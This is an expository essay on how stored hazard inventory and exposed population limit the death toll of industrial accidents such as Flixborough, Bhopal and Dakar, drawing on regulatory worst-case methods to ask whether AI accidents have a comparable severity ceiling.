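# Hazard inventory as a limit on industrial accident severity, and whether AI systems have one

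## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The hazard inventory of an industrial site is the quantity of stored energy, or of toxic or radioactive material, that an accident there could release. A chlorine tank cannot release more chlorine than it holds, and a reservoir cannot release more water than it holds. A release can kill only the people it reaches, so the inventory and the exposed population together set a physical limit on the harm that one accident at the site could do.

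Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software, so people can copy them cheaply, run many copies at once and connect them to networks that cover most of the world. They have no obvious equivalent to the size of a tank. If industrial accidents have a ceiling on their severity and AI accidents do not, then the history of factories, refineries and reactors is a poor guide to how bad an AI accident could get. This argument depends on several claims that could each be wrong, and on some terms from safety engineering.

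### Hazard, risk and severity

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains how it makes decisions, distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is the potential for harm arising from a thing's own properties. A risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something in a stated way. Severity is the amount of harm one accident does, usually measured in deaths.

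A risk can be low because an accident is unlikely or because the worst possible accident is mild. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, uses a lawn mower to sort safety measures by this difference. A power mower has a sharp blade that turns at high speed. The manufacturer covers the blade with a metal deck and fits a switch that disengages it when the user lets go of the handle. Both make a serious foot injury less likely, but neither changes what the blade would do to a foot that reached it. A string trimmer cuts grass with a plastic line instead of a blade. A careless person with a trimmer may well get hurt more often than a careful person with a mower, but the worst injury is much milder.

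Averages don't show how severe an accident could be. A one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a thousand deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Someone could treat these risks as equal when budgeting for a typical year, but not when asking how bad the worst year might be.

HSE prefers to treat the storage of a flammable liquid as the hazard, though the "true" hazard is arguably the liquid's flammability. Starting from storage points directly to what a firm can do: keep none, keep less, or keep something safer. Quantity matters because a stock of liquid, unlike flammability itself, has a size and so can limit how severe an accident can be.

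### Why forecasters want a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely or how large a new case will be. A family that wants to know how long its new kitchen will take can add up the time for each step in the builder's plan or ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. Asking the neighbours often works better, since the plan leaves out everything the builder failed to think of. But the family has to choose comparable neighbours, because the experience of those who only replaced their cupboards may mislead a family that is moving a load-bearing wall.

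AI systems that act through networks with little supervision are recent, so the record of accidents with them is short. A short record is least informative about the tail of the severity distribution, which holds the rare, very large accidents that are the most pressing concern. Forecasters can learn almost nothing about the one-in-a-thousand accident from thirty accidents. Yet anyone who writes a safety rule or prices an insurance policy needs some figure for the bad case now. It is natural to borrow from industry, which has a record of more than a century of explosions, leaks and collapses, many with a death toll and an official inquiry.

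### Flixborough and inherent safety

The idea that designers should shrink the worst possible accident, and not just guard against it, got its modern form from an explosion at a chemical works near the English village of Flixborough on 1 June 1974. The works, owned by Nypro, made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. One step in the process blew air through hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a chain of six reactors. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the official inquiry report, traces the failure to March, when one reactor cracked. The staff removed it and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, drawn only in chalk on the workshop floor, which gave way two months later.

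The cyclohexane was at 155°C, about 75 degrees above its normal boiling point, so it turned to vapour as it escaped, and the cloud ignited. Turney (2024), in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, puts the release at 10 to 15 tonnes and the blast at the equivalent of 15 to 45 tonnes of TNT, though estimates of the release differ. The explosion damaged 1,821 houses, but all 28 people it killed were on the site, 18 of them in the control room.

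That toll depended a good deal on luck. The main office block was completely destroyed, but it was empty because it was a weekend. Fields surrounded the works, and the nearest villages were half a mile away. The Department of Employment inquiry had no doubt that far more people would have died in a densely populated area. On a weekday, the same inventory would have put more people at risk.

There was so much cyclohexane to escape because only about 6% of it reacted on each pass through the reactors. The other 94% went round again, taking what Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, calls "free rides", so the plant had to hold a large volume of hot liquid to make a modest amount of product. The site also had 330,000 gallons in storage, roughly 1,200 tonnes. By Turney's figure, the vapour cloud held only about 1% as much as was in storage. Engineers call the share of an inventory that escapes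 the release fraction. Flixborough was a terrible accident, but its release fraction was low if the whole site counts as the inventory.

Most people blamed the Flixborough explosion on a badly designed pipe, and they were right. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, also saw that the explosion was so large because the plant had a large inventory. According to Flavell-While's profile, *Trevor Kletz*, he proposed converting more of the liquid on each pass and keeping less of it in the plant. He presented the general idea in a 1977 lecture and a 1978 article, both titled "What you don't have, can't leak". The approach became known as inherent safety, or more modestly as inherently safer design. Its ideal is a plant that uses so little dangerous material that a leak of all of it would hardly matter. Industry was slow to adopt the approach until the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal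 in India, after which many firms cut their stocks of toxic chemicals.

CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers, lists four strategies.

The simplest way to limit the severity of an accident is to use less hazardous material. An old method of making nitroglycerine, described in NEI Magazine, used a stirred pot holding about a tonne of explosive. Operators watched its temperature from one-legged stools so that they could not doze off. The pot was big because the mixing was slow, though engineers who asked about its size were told that the reaction was slow. The reaction was in fact fast, so they built a small reactor that mixed well, held about a kilogramme and produced nearly the same output. A blast wall of reasonable size could then protect the operator.

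Designers can also substitute a safer material, as when a swimming pool switches from cylinders of chlorine gas to a solid disinfectant, or use the same material in a milder form. Hendershot describes a plant that replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water. This cut the distance a dangerous cloud could travel by a factor of up to ten, which put fewer people at risk.

The remaining strategy is to simplify. A see-through tank, for example, lets an operator check the level by eye instead of trusting a gauge. Unlike the other strategies, this makes a mistake less likely without changing the tank's contents. Kletz's list had "limitation of effects" where later lists have "simplify", and his version fits the subject of ceilings better.

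The usual practice, by contrast, is to accept the hazard and add equipment to control it. Alarms, cut-off valves and sprinklers can work very well, but they can also break or go untested for years. According to the article in NEI Magazine, automatic equipment may free a plant from dependence on its operator, but the plant then depends on the people who design, install and maintain the equipment, who also make errors. The Department of Employment inquiry had already raised the concern that in some plants the added complexity might create more danger than it removed. A limit on loss that depends on a device, a setting or a rule is an engineered cap, and it can fail in a way that a limit set by the absence of a chemical cannot.

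A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Early refrigerators used ammonia or sulphur dioxide, which could poison people nearby. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced them in the 1930s and removed that danger, but much later scientists discovered that the new gases damaged the ozone layer. The substitution had replaced a local hazard with a global one that nobody at the time could have foreseen.

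The severity of an accident is also limited by how many people are nearby. Kletz's saying about this, repeated by Edwards (2022) in *Words from the Wise*, was "People who are not there cannot be killed." The sociologist Charles Perrow built a wider theory from the same two factors, the size of the hazard and the number of people exposed to it. According to American Scientist's summary of his book *The Next Catastrophe*, vulnerability comes from concentrations of energy, of population, and of economic and political power. His examples include ninety-ton railway cars of chlorine passing through cities. Perrow extended the analysis to nuclear plants, the electricity grid and the Internet, according to the review in Homeland Security Affairs, so the idea that a network can be a dangerous concentration is older than today's AI systems.

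### The argument, and what would refute it

Sorting technologies by whether their harm stays local has a precedent outside AI. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) contrasts nuclear energy with genetically modified crops. Nuclear accidents can be very bad, but on this view their scale is much smaller than global, so ordinary weighing of costs and benefits will do while the quantities stay small. Modified organisms, by contrast, pose a systemic risk even in small amounts. Both halves of that comparison are open to dispute. The argument about AI has a similar shape, with one more step about what a historical record can teach:

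1. What an industrial site holds, and how many people are within reach of it, limit how many people an accident there can kill.
2. That limit governs the upper tail of the accident record. The worst industrial accidents are no worse than they are because of it.
3. AI systems have no comparable limit.
4. A record of accidents that had a limit cannot show how bad accidents without one may be.

The conclusion is that industrial accidents are the wrong reference class for the severity of AI accidents.

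Premise 1 is nearly a truism if it means only that a tank cannot spill more than it contains. It becomes useful, and can be refuted, once someone calculates the maximum death toll beforehand from the full stock and the full exposed population. An accident that killed more people than that would count against the premise. This might happen if the accident produced a poison nobody had listed, or if damage at one site set off a chain of accidents at others.

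Premise 2 would fail if the largest accidents on record were far below their ceilings. The wind, the time of day and the length of the warning would then have determined the death tolls, as the day of the week partly did at Flixborough, and the ceilings would exist without having limited the tolls. The premise would also be in doubt if the statistics showed no sign of a cutoff, meaning a size at which the tail of the distribution ends or starts to fall much faster.

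There are at least two ways to refute premise 3. One is to find a quantity that limits an AI system's harm as tonnage limits a leak, perhaps the number of machines it can run on or accounts it can use. Another is to show that AI systems can kill only through physical things that already have limits on the harm they can do. For example, an AI system that opens the valve on a chlorine tank releases no more chlorine than the tank holds. Whether the same failure could open a thousand tanks would then depend on the failure's footprint, the set of people, places or machines it reaches.

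To rebut premise 4, a critic would need a way to learn about accidents without a severity limit from accidents that have one. If deaths rose regularly with inventory across sites of very different sizes, a forecaster could extend the trend past the largest existing site. The record would then be informative, though such a long extrapolation would deserve suspicion.

If any of the four premises is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but industry could still be a poor reference class for some other reason. The conclusion is also only about severity. Even if all four premises hold, the industrial record could be useful for studying how often accidents happen and why organisations ignore warnings.

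### Three meanings of "no ceiling"

Premise 3 is ambiguous, and people who agree with it may be agreeing with different things.

"No ceiling" can mean that, for any number of deaths, an accident could cause more. This cannot be literally true of deaths among people now alive, because there are about eight billion of them. It could make sense for a count that includes people not yet born.

A weaker reading is that there is a limit, but it is the world's population, because everyone is exposed. In practice this can be hard to distinguish from having no limit. A forecaster with data on a few hundred accidents, the worst of which killed thousands of people, could not tell whether the tail of the distribution ends at eight billion deaths or continues indefinitely.

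The phrase can also mean a limit that nobody can compute in advance. An AI system, as deployed by a particular firm, may be unable to kill more than ten people, but no inspector can determine that limit by examining the system, as they could for a tank by reading its volume and counting the houses within a mile. This meaning concerns only what people know, so the actual limit could still be quite low.

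The reading that the limit is as large as humanity needs different evidence from the reading that it is unknown. Proof that one failure could spread to every connected computer would bear on the first, though it would not explain how the failure kills people. Repeated surprises in testing would suggest that nobody can compute the limit, but would not show how large it is. Better measurement might find a limit that is merely unknown, but it will not help if the limit is known to be as large as humanity. The choice then is between reducing what the system can reach and relying on an engineered cap.

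## How inventory and exposed population limit deaths

The physical ceiling of a chemical site is the greatest number of deaths that one accident there could cause, whatever goes wrong. For a poison, it is either the number of lethal doses stored there or the number of people the poison could reach, whichever is smaller. An accident at a plant with a million lethal doses and 2,000 people within reach could kill at most 2,000 people. If a laboratory in the middle of a city held only enough poison to kill 50 people, the ceiling would be 50.

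That much is arithmetic, but a ceiling is only a useful guide to severity if bad accidents come somewhere near it.

### Chlorine, dose by dose

In *Quantification as a means of control of toxic hazards* (1982), Marshall calculated how many people a tonne of chlorine could kill. European governments were then deciding which chemicals needed special controls, and in what quantities. A dose of about 150 milligrams has an even chance of killing an adult. A tonne contains nearly seven million such doses, so in theory it could kill about 3.5 million people.

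Marshall compared this with the gas attack near Ypres, Belgium, in April 1915. German troops released 166 tonnes of chlorine upwind of Allied soldiers who had no masks and did not expect it. By Marshall's figures, about 5,000 men died, or 30 per tonne. The Germans had released roughly 100,000 fatal doses for each man who died.

The toll of 5,000 is probably much too high. According to Jones's *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (2015), the Allies exaggerated it for propaganda, and the true number is impossible to calculate but may lie between 800 and 1,400. Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915* and ChemistryViews put it at a little over 1,000. Jones's range and his figure of 150 tonnes imply 5 to 9 deaths per tonne, or about 400,000 to 650,000 fatal doses per death. This supports Marshall's case, since the gap between doses and deaths was even wider than he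 thought.

Five months later the British tried chlorine at Loos, in an attack planned on a similar scale. The wind was wrong and the Germans had masks. Jones reports that the gas killed seven British soldiers and no Germans.

Industrial chlorine releases have killed even fewer people per tonne than the attack at Ypres. Marshall had earlier proposed the mortality index, which is the number of deaths per tonne released in past accidents. For industrial chlorine it was 0.33, or about one death for every three tonnes, and nearly all the dead were employees. At that rate, more than ten million fatal doses escape for each person killed.

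Marshall also tested a typical estimate that someone living close to a chlorine plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying in a release. The world had about 1,000 major chlorine installations, and Marshall assumed that 4,000 people lived near each, so four members of the public should have died every year. Judging from the records, about one died every six years. Either the risk was well below one in a million or chance had kept the number of deaths unusually low.

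### Getting the poison to people

Marshall dismissed claims that an orange-sized piece of some poison could kill everyone in London. Such claims leave out how the poison would get into several million bodies. It needs a carrier, which Marshall calls a vector, and "dispersive energy" to spread it.

Chlorine has plenty of this energy because firms store it as a liquid under pressure. When a tank fails, 25 to 30% of the spilled liquid turns to gas at once. The rest forms a pool at -34°C, which evaporates as it draws heat from its surroundings. The gas is about 2.5 times as dense as air, and the cloud drifts with the wind until turbulence dilutes it. It is harmless after perhaps a kilometre. People who get indoors and seal the windows may avoid most of it. HSE notes that wind may disperse a toxic cloud within minutes, though in some weather people could breathe it for hours.

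Marshall ranks gases liquefied under pressure as the most dangerous of equally toxic substances, followed by compressed gases, gases stored as refrigerated liquids, liquids under pressure, and liquids at ordinary temperature and pressure. Solids come last because powder stays in place unless something disperses it.

Two Italian accidents in 1976 fit the ranking. At Manfredonia a pressurised column burst and scattered about 10 tonnes of arsenic oxides over 10 square kilometres. Nobody died, and of 200 people examined, 30 had slight arsenic poisoning. At Seveso a runaway reaction released two or three kilograms of dioxin, an extremely toxic solid, in a cloud of other vapours. Nobody died there either, so a severity scale that counts only deaths would rate the accident at zero, even though 733 people had to leave their homes more or less permanently and the cost came to about £70 million.

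The European draft rules took little account of dispersive energy. They set the threshold at 50 tonnes for chlorine and one kilogram for mustard gas, an oily liquid that hardly evaporates. These thresholds implied that mustard gas was 50,000 times as dangerous, though chlorine had killed more people per tonne in the First World War.

Marshall proposed keeping listed tonnages for common chemicals such as chlorine and ammonia, and controlling the rest by counting lethal doses. Special controls would apply to any pressurised system that could release more than 100 million unit doses as vapour, aerosol, fume or smoke. A unit dose is the amount per animal that would kill half of a group of one-kilogram animals, so the threshold equals about 1.4 million doses for 70-kilogram adults. For persistent poisons such as dioxin, Marshall suggested a threshold ten to a hundred times lower. This count is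 close to a direct measure of hazard inventory, but it includes only doses that pressure could spread.

Najjar (2007), in *Using historic accident data to estimate the potential fatalities*, a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, rejected the counting of lethal doses. By Najjar's calculation, one release of 300 tonnes of ammonia contained 12.2 million lethal doses, but it killed 12 people. The count is therefore useless for forecasting deaths. Marshall wanted it only for deciding which sites deserve scrutiny, which requires only that it put them in roughly the right order. Even that is doubtful, because by Marshall's own figures ammonia is about 1/200 as toxic as chlorine but killed about 1/15 as many people per tonne.

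### Do larger releases kill more people?

If most of the doses never reach anyone, the tonnage released may be a poor guide to the death toll. Specialists disagreed about this for toxic gases. According to Najjar, Marshall concluded that deaths rise in proportion to the tonnage released. Wilson, in *Flixborough versus Seveso*, reviewed serious releases of toxic gas and could not relate casualties to the quantity released or even to the rate of release. He attributed this partly to evacuation and partly to luck, when the wind happened to carry the cloud over thinly populated land. But his list included only accidents with at least four deaths, and leaving out the less deadly releases could easily hide a real relationship.

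Najjar had more data for fires and explosions, including 71 hydrocarbon accidents with a known tonnage. Hydrocarbons are fuels such as petrol, propane and natural gas. Najjar sorted the accidents by size into a dozen classes, divided the deaths in each class by the tonnes, and fitted a line to the logarithms. With *m* as the mass in tonnes, the result was:

deaths per tonne = 2.55 × *m*^(−0.67)

Multiplying both sides by *m* gives the number of deaths:

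deaths = 2.55 × *m*^(0.33)

The exponent of 0.33 means that deaths rise roughly with the cube root of the amount released. The formula gives two or three deaths for a release of one tonne and about 25, or about ten times as many, for 1,000 tonnes.

The formula accounts for 85% of the variation between classes, but this figure overstates how well mass predicts deaths, because deaths per tonne already has mass in the denominator. If every accident killed exactly five people, whatever its size, deaths per tonne would fall as *m*^(−1) with a perfect fit, even though mass had no effect on deaths. An exponent of zero would mean that deaths rise in proportion to tonnage. Najjar's exponent of −0.67 is closer to the no-effect value of −1 than to zero.

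Averaging within classes also hides most of the scatter, as Najjar acknowledges. Across all the individual fires and explosions with a known mass, the rank correlation between mass and deaths was only 0.3 (1 would mean the larger accident was always deadlier). For transport accidents it was close to zero. Even the averages for the hydrocarbon classes don't rise steadily with mass. Seventeen accidents of roughly 14 to 45 tonnes killed an average of 27 people each, while eleven of roughly 45 to 144 tonnes killed an average of three. A fire involving 6,000 tonnes killed 650 people in Mexico City in 1984, but the largest release in the set, 95,000 tonnes, killed 52.

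Reporting also distorts the slope. Databases seldom include small leaks that hurt nobody, so small accidents look deadlier on record than they are. If those leaks were included, deaths would probably rise faster with tonnage than in the formula.

When checking the predictions of a related formula, Najjar excluded four accidents that had each killed more than 100 people, including the Mexico City fire. The main reason given was that their surroundings were extraordinarily crowded, to a degree nobody would tolerate today. This is reasonable for a designer comparing plants that will stand well outside towns, but those four accidents are the most useful in the set for studying how bad accidents can get.

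This trend is too loose for a forecaster to extend it beyond the largest existing site, so it does not rebut premise 4.

### Dakar and Bhopal

In March 1992 a tank of ammonia burst at a peanut-oil mill near the port of Dakar, in Senegal. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) reports that it released 22 tonnes and killed 129 people. That is nearly six deaths per tonne, about 300 times Marshall's average of 0.02 for ammonia. It was lunchtime, and the cloud settled over the mill and nearby offices and restaurants. Because it was Ramadan, the schools were closed and the restaurants were less busy than usual. AIChE's model estimates up to 700 deaths on a normal day. In the same model, the burst kills everyone within almost 200 metres but only one person in a thousand at 500 metres, so the death toll depends heavily on how many people are close to the tank.

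The tank's authorised load was only 17.7 tonnes, but staff had overfilled it for years, which cracked it. An estimate based on the authorised load would have understated the inventory by more than four tonnes. The permit was an engineered cap that staff could exceed, so the real limit was the tank's volume.

Bhopal is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that accidents stay far below their ceilings. The plant, in central India, belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide and made the pesticide Sevin, using ingredients that included methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and highly poisonous liquid. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, explains that the authorities at first approved the plant only to mix pesticides from ingredients made elsewhere, including fairly small amounts of imported MIC. Competition then led the company to make its own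 ingredients there, on land zoned for light industry and commerce.

The site had three MIC tanks, each able to hold about 50 tonnes. *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (French Ministry for Sustainable Development, 2014) reports that one tank was supposed to stay empty as a reserve and the others to be no more than half full. On the night of 2 December 1984, one tank held 42 tonnes. Water got in, by a route still in dispute, and reacted with the MIC. The heat set off further reactions, the temperature reached about 200°C, and the pressure broke a safety disc and opened a valve.

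The Bhopal plant had equipment to limit a gas release, but the refrigeration had been off for months, the tower for neutralising escaping gas was barely working, and the flare for burning off the rest was dismantled for maintenance. About 40 tonnes escaped, or about 95% of what was in the tank. At Flixborough, the cloud amounted to about 1% of the stock in storage. Other estimates of the Bhopal release are lower. *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters* gives 27 tonnes, and Amnesty International's *30 years is too long… to get justice* (2014) gives about 24.

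Conditions that night were highly effective at delivering the gas to people. A layer of warmer air kept the cloud near the ground, and a weak wind pushed it into the shantytowns beside the plant, where people were asleep. Many of these settlements had grown up after the plant opened, partly to house its workers. The 120 people on site heard an alarm at about half past midnight, and most of them fled upwind. The public siren sounded two hours later, after nearly all the gas had escaped.

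Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. The state government's figure is 3,787, of whom 2,259 died immediately. Broughton gives about 3,800 immediate deaths, reports estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days, and adds 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The French ministry reports totals as high as 25,000. *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster*, a campaign group's page, cites Amnesty, which found no evidence that the government had tried systematically to record the deaths. People estimated the early toll from burial grounds, funeral pyres, shrouds and the accounts of truck drivers who moved the bodies. Sharma (2026), in *Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, reports that about 150,000 surviving victims are still under treatment.

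| Release | Tonnes | Deaths | Deaths per tonne | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ypres, chlorine | 166 | about 5,000 | 30 | Marshall |
| Ypres, lower estimate | 150 | 800 to 1,400 | 5 to 9 | Jones |
| Industrial chlorine, average | | | 0.33 | Marshall |
| Industrial ammonia, average | | | 0.02 | Marshall |
| Dakar, ammonia | 22 | 129 | 6 | AIChE |
| Bhopal, MIC, official toll | 40 | 3,787 | 95 | French Ministry for Sustainable Development |
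| Bhopal, MIC, highest toll | 40 | 25,000 | 625 | French Ministry for Sustainable Development |

Even on the official toll, Bhopal killed nearly 300 times as many people per tonne as the average chlorine spill. A lower tonnage would make the ratio higher. MIC is more toxic than chlorine, which must account for part of the difference, but it is hard to say how much from a single accident. Najjar left MIC out of a comparison between toxicity and deaths per tonne because there was only one accident and because so many people lived beside the plant. Dakar also killed about 300 times as many people per tonne as the average for the same chemical, so a difference in toxicity cannot explain its ratio.

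A count of lethal doses has to include whatever the stock could turn into. The cloud at Bhopal may have contained more than MIC. Broughton notes that MIC heated to 200°C can produce hydrogen cyanide, that some victims had the cherry-red blood typical of cyanide poisoning, and that many improved after treatment with a cyanide antidote. Union Carbide denied that any cyanide was present. At Seveso the dioxin was normally a very minor by-product, but a fault in the process produced much more of it. Wilson thought the prospect of screening for every such product was daunting.

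Lower toxicity would not have reduced the maximum possible death toll at Bhopal. If MIC had been only as toxic as chlorine, 40 tonnes would still have contained about 140 million lethal doses, far more than the number of people in reach in a city of about a million. The Indian government counted more than half a million people exposed, while *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* gives more than 200,000. Depending on which figures are right, between 1% and 12% of them died. Most of the people in reach survived the worst chemical accident on record, even though almost the whole tank was released at night into a crowded district.

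Kletz's maxim about what a plant doesn't have applies especially well to Bhopal, because MIC was an intermediate, made in one step and used up in a later one. The French ministry's account concludes that the plant should not have stored it in such quantities. Large German and Japanese companies would not keep it in large tanks, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. Sevin could also be made by combining the same raw materials in a different order, which produced a less toxic intermediate but cost more.

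### How firm the ceiling is

Premise 1 holds for chemicals. None of these accidents killed more people than there were lethal doses in the stock or people nearby, and it is hard to see how one could, as long as the count of doses includes the products of a runaway reaction.

This ceiling is far above the number of deaths a release is likely to cause, though. A plant usually holds many more lethal doses than there are people within reach, so the number of people sets the limit, and the inventory matters mainly because a larger cloud travels further before it thins out. The ceiling also counts everyone around the plant, since the wind could blow in any direction, while an actual cloud covers only a strip on one side. And the number of people nearby can grow without any change at the plant, as it did at Bhopal.

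An inspector who calculated the ceiling on deaths at Bhopal in 1984 would have got a figure in the hundreds of thousands, and would have been right to be alarmed. The same method would have given frightening figures for many chlorine plants that have never killed anyone off site. Most of the difference in death tolls came from how the poison reached people and how many people were nearby.

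## Worst-case estimates in chemical safety law

The physical ceiling is too crude for day-to-day regulation. Regulators want a figure that every company calculates the same way and that distinguishes one plant from another. In the United States, they use the worst-case release scenario. Congress passed the underlying law in 1990 in response to Bhopal and to a release at Institute, West Virginia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TPC Group, LLC* (2024), a complaint about an explosion in Texas.

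The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program, which covers 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances. A company that holds more than a threshold quantity of any of them must estimate how far the worst release could reach and how many people live within that distance.

### From a tank to a circle on the map

EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), a guide for chemical distributors, gives the steps for a toxic gas:

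1. Find the single vessel or pipe that holds the most.
2. Assume that all of its contents escape at ground level in ten minutes.
3. Assume a wind of 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and very stable air, which hardly dilutes the gas.
4. Calculate how far the cloud travels before it thins to the toxic endpoint, a concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or irreversible harm.

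The company then draws a circle of that radius around the vessel and counts the residents inside it.

In a worst-case estimate, a facility cannot argue that a vessel is unlikely to fail, and it need not explain how the vessel would fail. It may count on a dike or a building to hold back the release, but not on valves, sprays or scrubbers, which have to work during the accident. At Bhopal, a forecast that relied on such equipment would have been badly wrong.

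The ammonia tank at Dakar makes a good test, although Senegal is outside the programme. Its 22 tonnes come to 48,500 pounds, or 4,850 pounds a minute for ten minutes. For ammonia in a built-up area, EPA's formula is:

distance in miles = 0.0443 × (pounds per minute)^0.478

The legal worst-case distance is 2.6 miles, or 4.1 kilometres. In AIChE's model of the Dakar accident, only one person in a thousand died at 500 metres. The legal circle has nearly 70 times the area of a circle drawn at 500 metres, mostly because its edge marks where serious injury becomes possible, and death usually requires a much higher dose. The count of people inside the legal circle therefore shows how many might need protection, and it will nearly always be far larger than the death toll. It can also miss people because it includes only residents. Many of those near the Dakar tank at lunchtime worked or ate there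 and may have lived elsewhere.

In open country the same release would reach 4.0 miles, because there are fewer buildings and trees to stir the air and dilute the gas. As a town grows, the release would reach less far, but more people would live within its range.

A company may also count a written procedure that limits how full the vessel gets, so a worst-case estimate can depend on an engineered cap. At Dakar, where staff ignored the authorised load, basing the estimate on that load would have shortened the circle only from 2.6 miles to 2.3, because distance grows more slowly than mass.

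The method gives very long distances for very toxic substances. If the 42 tonnes of MIC in the tank at Bhopal had spilled and evaporated on a warm day, EPA's formulas would put the endpoint well over 100 miles away. That is surely far beyond the range where the formulas are meaningful, and under the guide, companies are to report any distance above 25 miles as 25.

Companies must also file an alternative scenario that is more likely than the worst case, and for this one they can assume ordinary weather and working safety equipment. In one of the guide's examples, a quarter-inch hole in a chlorine tank releases 160 pounds a minute, and the gas would reach about 0.6 miles in open country. The worst-case distance for a tank holding 20,000 pounds of chlorine is 9.3 miles. Nuclear regulators considered likelihood when defining the limiting case itself, which they called the maximum credible accident,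 the worst one they treated as believable.

### Why a thousand times the fuel reaches ten times as far

For a flammable gas, the company assumes that the contents of the largest vessel form a cloud and explode. The endpoint is a blast pressure of one pound per square inch above normal, enough to shatter windows and partly wreck houses. The guide gives this formula for the distance *D* in miles:

*D* = 0.0037 × (*Q* × *H* / *H*_TNT)^(1/3)

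*Q* is the mass in pounds, *H* is the energy that a pound of the fuel gives off when it burns, and *H*_TNT is the figure for TNT. The constant 0.0037 includes an assumption that only 10% of the fuel takes part in the explosion. For propane the formula reduces to:

*D* = 0.0080 × *Q*^(1/3)

| Propane in the vessel | Distance to the endpoint | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) | 0.17 miles | 0.09 square miles |
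| 10,000,000 pounds (4,500 tonnes) | 1.7 miles | 9.3 square miles |

The formula for blast distance uses the cube root of the amount of propane because a blast's energy spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. An explosion of a thousand times as much propane therefore reaches ten times as far and covers a hundred times the area. If population density is uniform, it endangers a hundred times as many people.

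The larger quantity is realistic for a big site. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the 2019 explosion at TPC Group's plant in Port Neches, Texas, led to the evacuation of about 50,000 people and the release of more than 11 million pounds of regulated substances, though not in a single cloud.

The area endangered by a toxic gas release grows nearly in proportion to the tonnage. For example, a thousand times as much ammonia reaches about 27 times as far and covers about 740 times the area. Marshall thought that deaths from toxic gas also grew nearly in proportion to the tonnage. The area endangered by an explosion grows more slowly, with the two-thirds power of the mass. Deaths in Najjar's data on hydrocarbon accidents rose more slowly still, though gaps in the databases probably account for some of the difference.

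The cube root complicates inherent safety, because splitting a stock makes the worst accident milder without necessarily lowering the total risk. Suppose a company replaces a tank of ten million pounds with a thousand tanks of 10,000 pounds each, all far apart. The worst single explosion now covers a hundredth of the area, but the thousand small circles together cover ten times the area of the old one, so more people live near a tank. If the tanks instead stand side by side, one fire may spread to all of them, yet the worst case in the company's filing shrinks as much as if they were far apart.

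### Tonnage thresholds in Europe

European law starts from the tonnage on the whole site. The Seveso Directive, which takes its name from the 1976 dioxin accident, sets two thresholds for each substance or class of substance. Above the lower one, a company must notify the authorities and have a written policy for preventing major accidents. Above the upper one, it must also produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. The thresholds in the current version, Seveso III (2012), include:

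| Substance | Lower threshold (tonnes) | Upper threshold (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 50 | 200 |

The upper threshold for methyl isocyanate is 0.15 tonnes, and the tank at Bhopal held 280 times that amount. The upper threshold for chlorine is 25 tonnes, half the figure in the draft that Marshall criticised.

Toxic substances count together towards a threshold, even if a site holds only a moderate amount of each. The company divides the quantity of each substance by that substance's threshold and adds up the results. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine (0.6 of the upper threshold) and 100 tonnes of ammonia (0.5) has a total of 1.1, which puts it in the upper tier because the total is above 1.

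This measure of hazard inventory is more complete than the American worst case because it covers everything on the site. But tonnage alone does not show how far a release could reach or how many people it could affect. A site with 25 tonnes of chlorine in open fields is in the same tier as one with 25 tonnes in a city, although the most harm an accident could do may differ by a factor of a thousand.

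The directive also requires authorities to identify sites so close together that an accident at one could set off or worsen an accident at another. Engineers call this a domino effect, and it can also happen between vessels on one site.

### Whether the legal worst case is an upper bound

EPA acknowledges in its guide that a company may be able to think of scenarios that would release more than the worst-case quantity it files, but doesn't require the company to model them. If two vessels are connected, the company counts only the one containing more of the chemical. EPA applies the same rule when there is a closed valve between the vessels, though someone could open the valve by mistake or it could leak.

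EPA bases the worst case on a single vessel, which is odd because it groups vessels when deciding whether the programme applies. Its definition of a "process" includes connected vessels and separate vessels close enough for a single release to involve them. A company may therefore have to file a plan because of the combined contents of twenty tanks, but base its worst case on only one of them.

A fire at the Praxair gas depot in St. Louis on 24 June 2005 shows how much the two quantities can differ. According to EPA, a small fire in one cylinder of propylene spread to the cylinders around it, and then to others containing acetylene and propane. It consumed 8,000 cylinders, almost the depot's entire stock of flammable gas. In October 2006, a fire among many small containers at a hazardous waste site in Apex, North Carolina, released a toxic cloud that forced 16,000 people to leave their homes.

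These fires involved far more material than any single container held, but that doesn't prove the harm reached further than a single-vessel estimate would predict. Cylinders that burst one after another make many small blasts, and the cube-root formula applies to each separately. But the formula covers only the pressure wave. It gives a distance of about 200 feet for a cylinder holding 100 pounds of propane, while exploding cylinders at St. Louis flew up to 800 feet and started fires in the neighbourhood.

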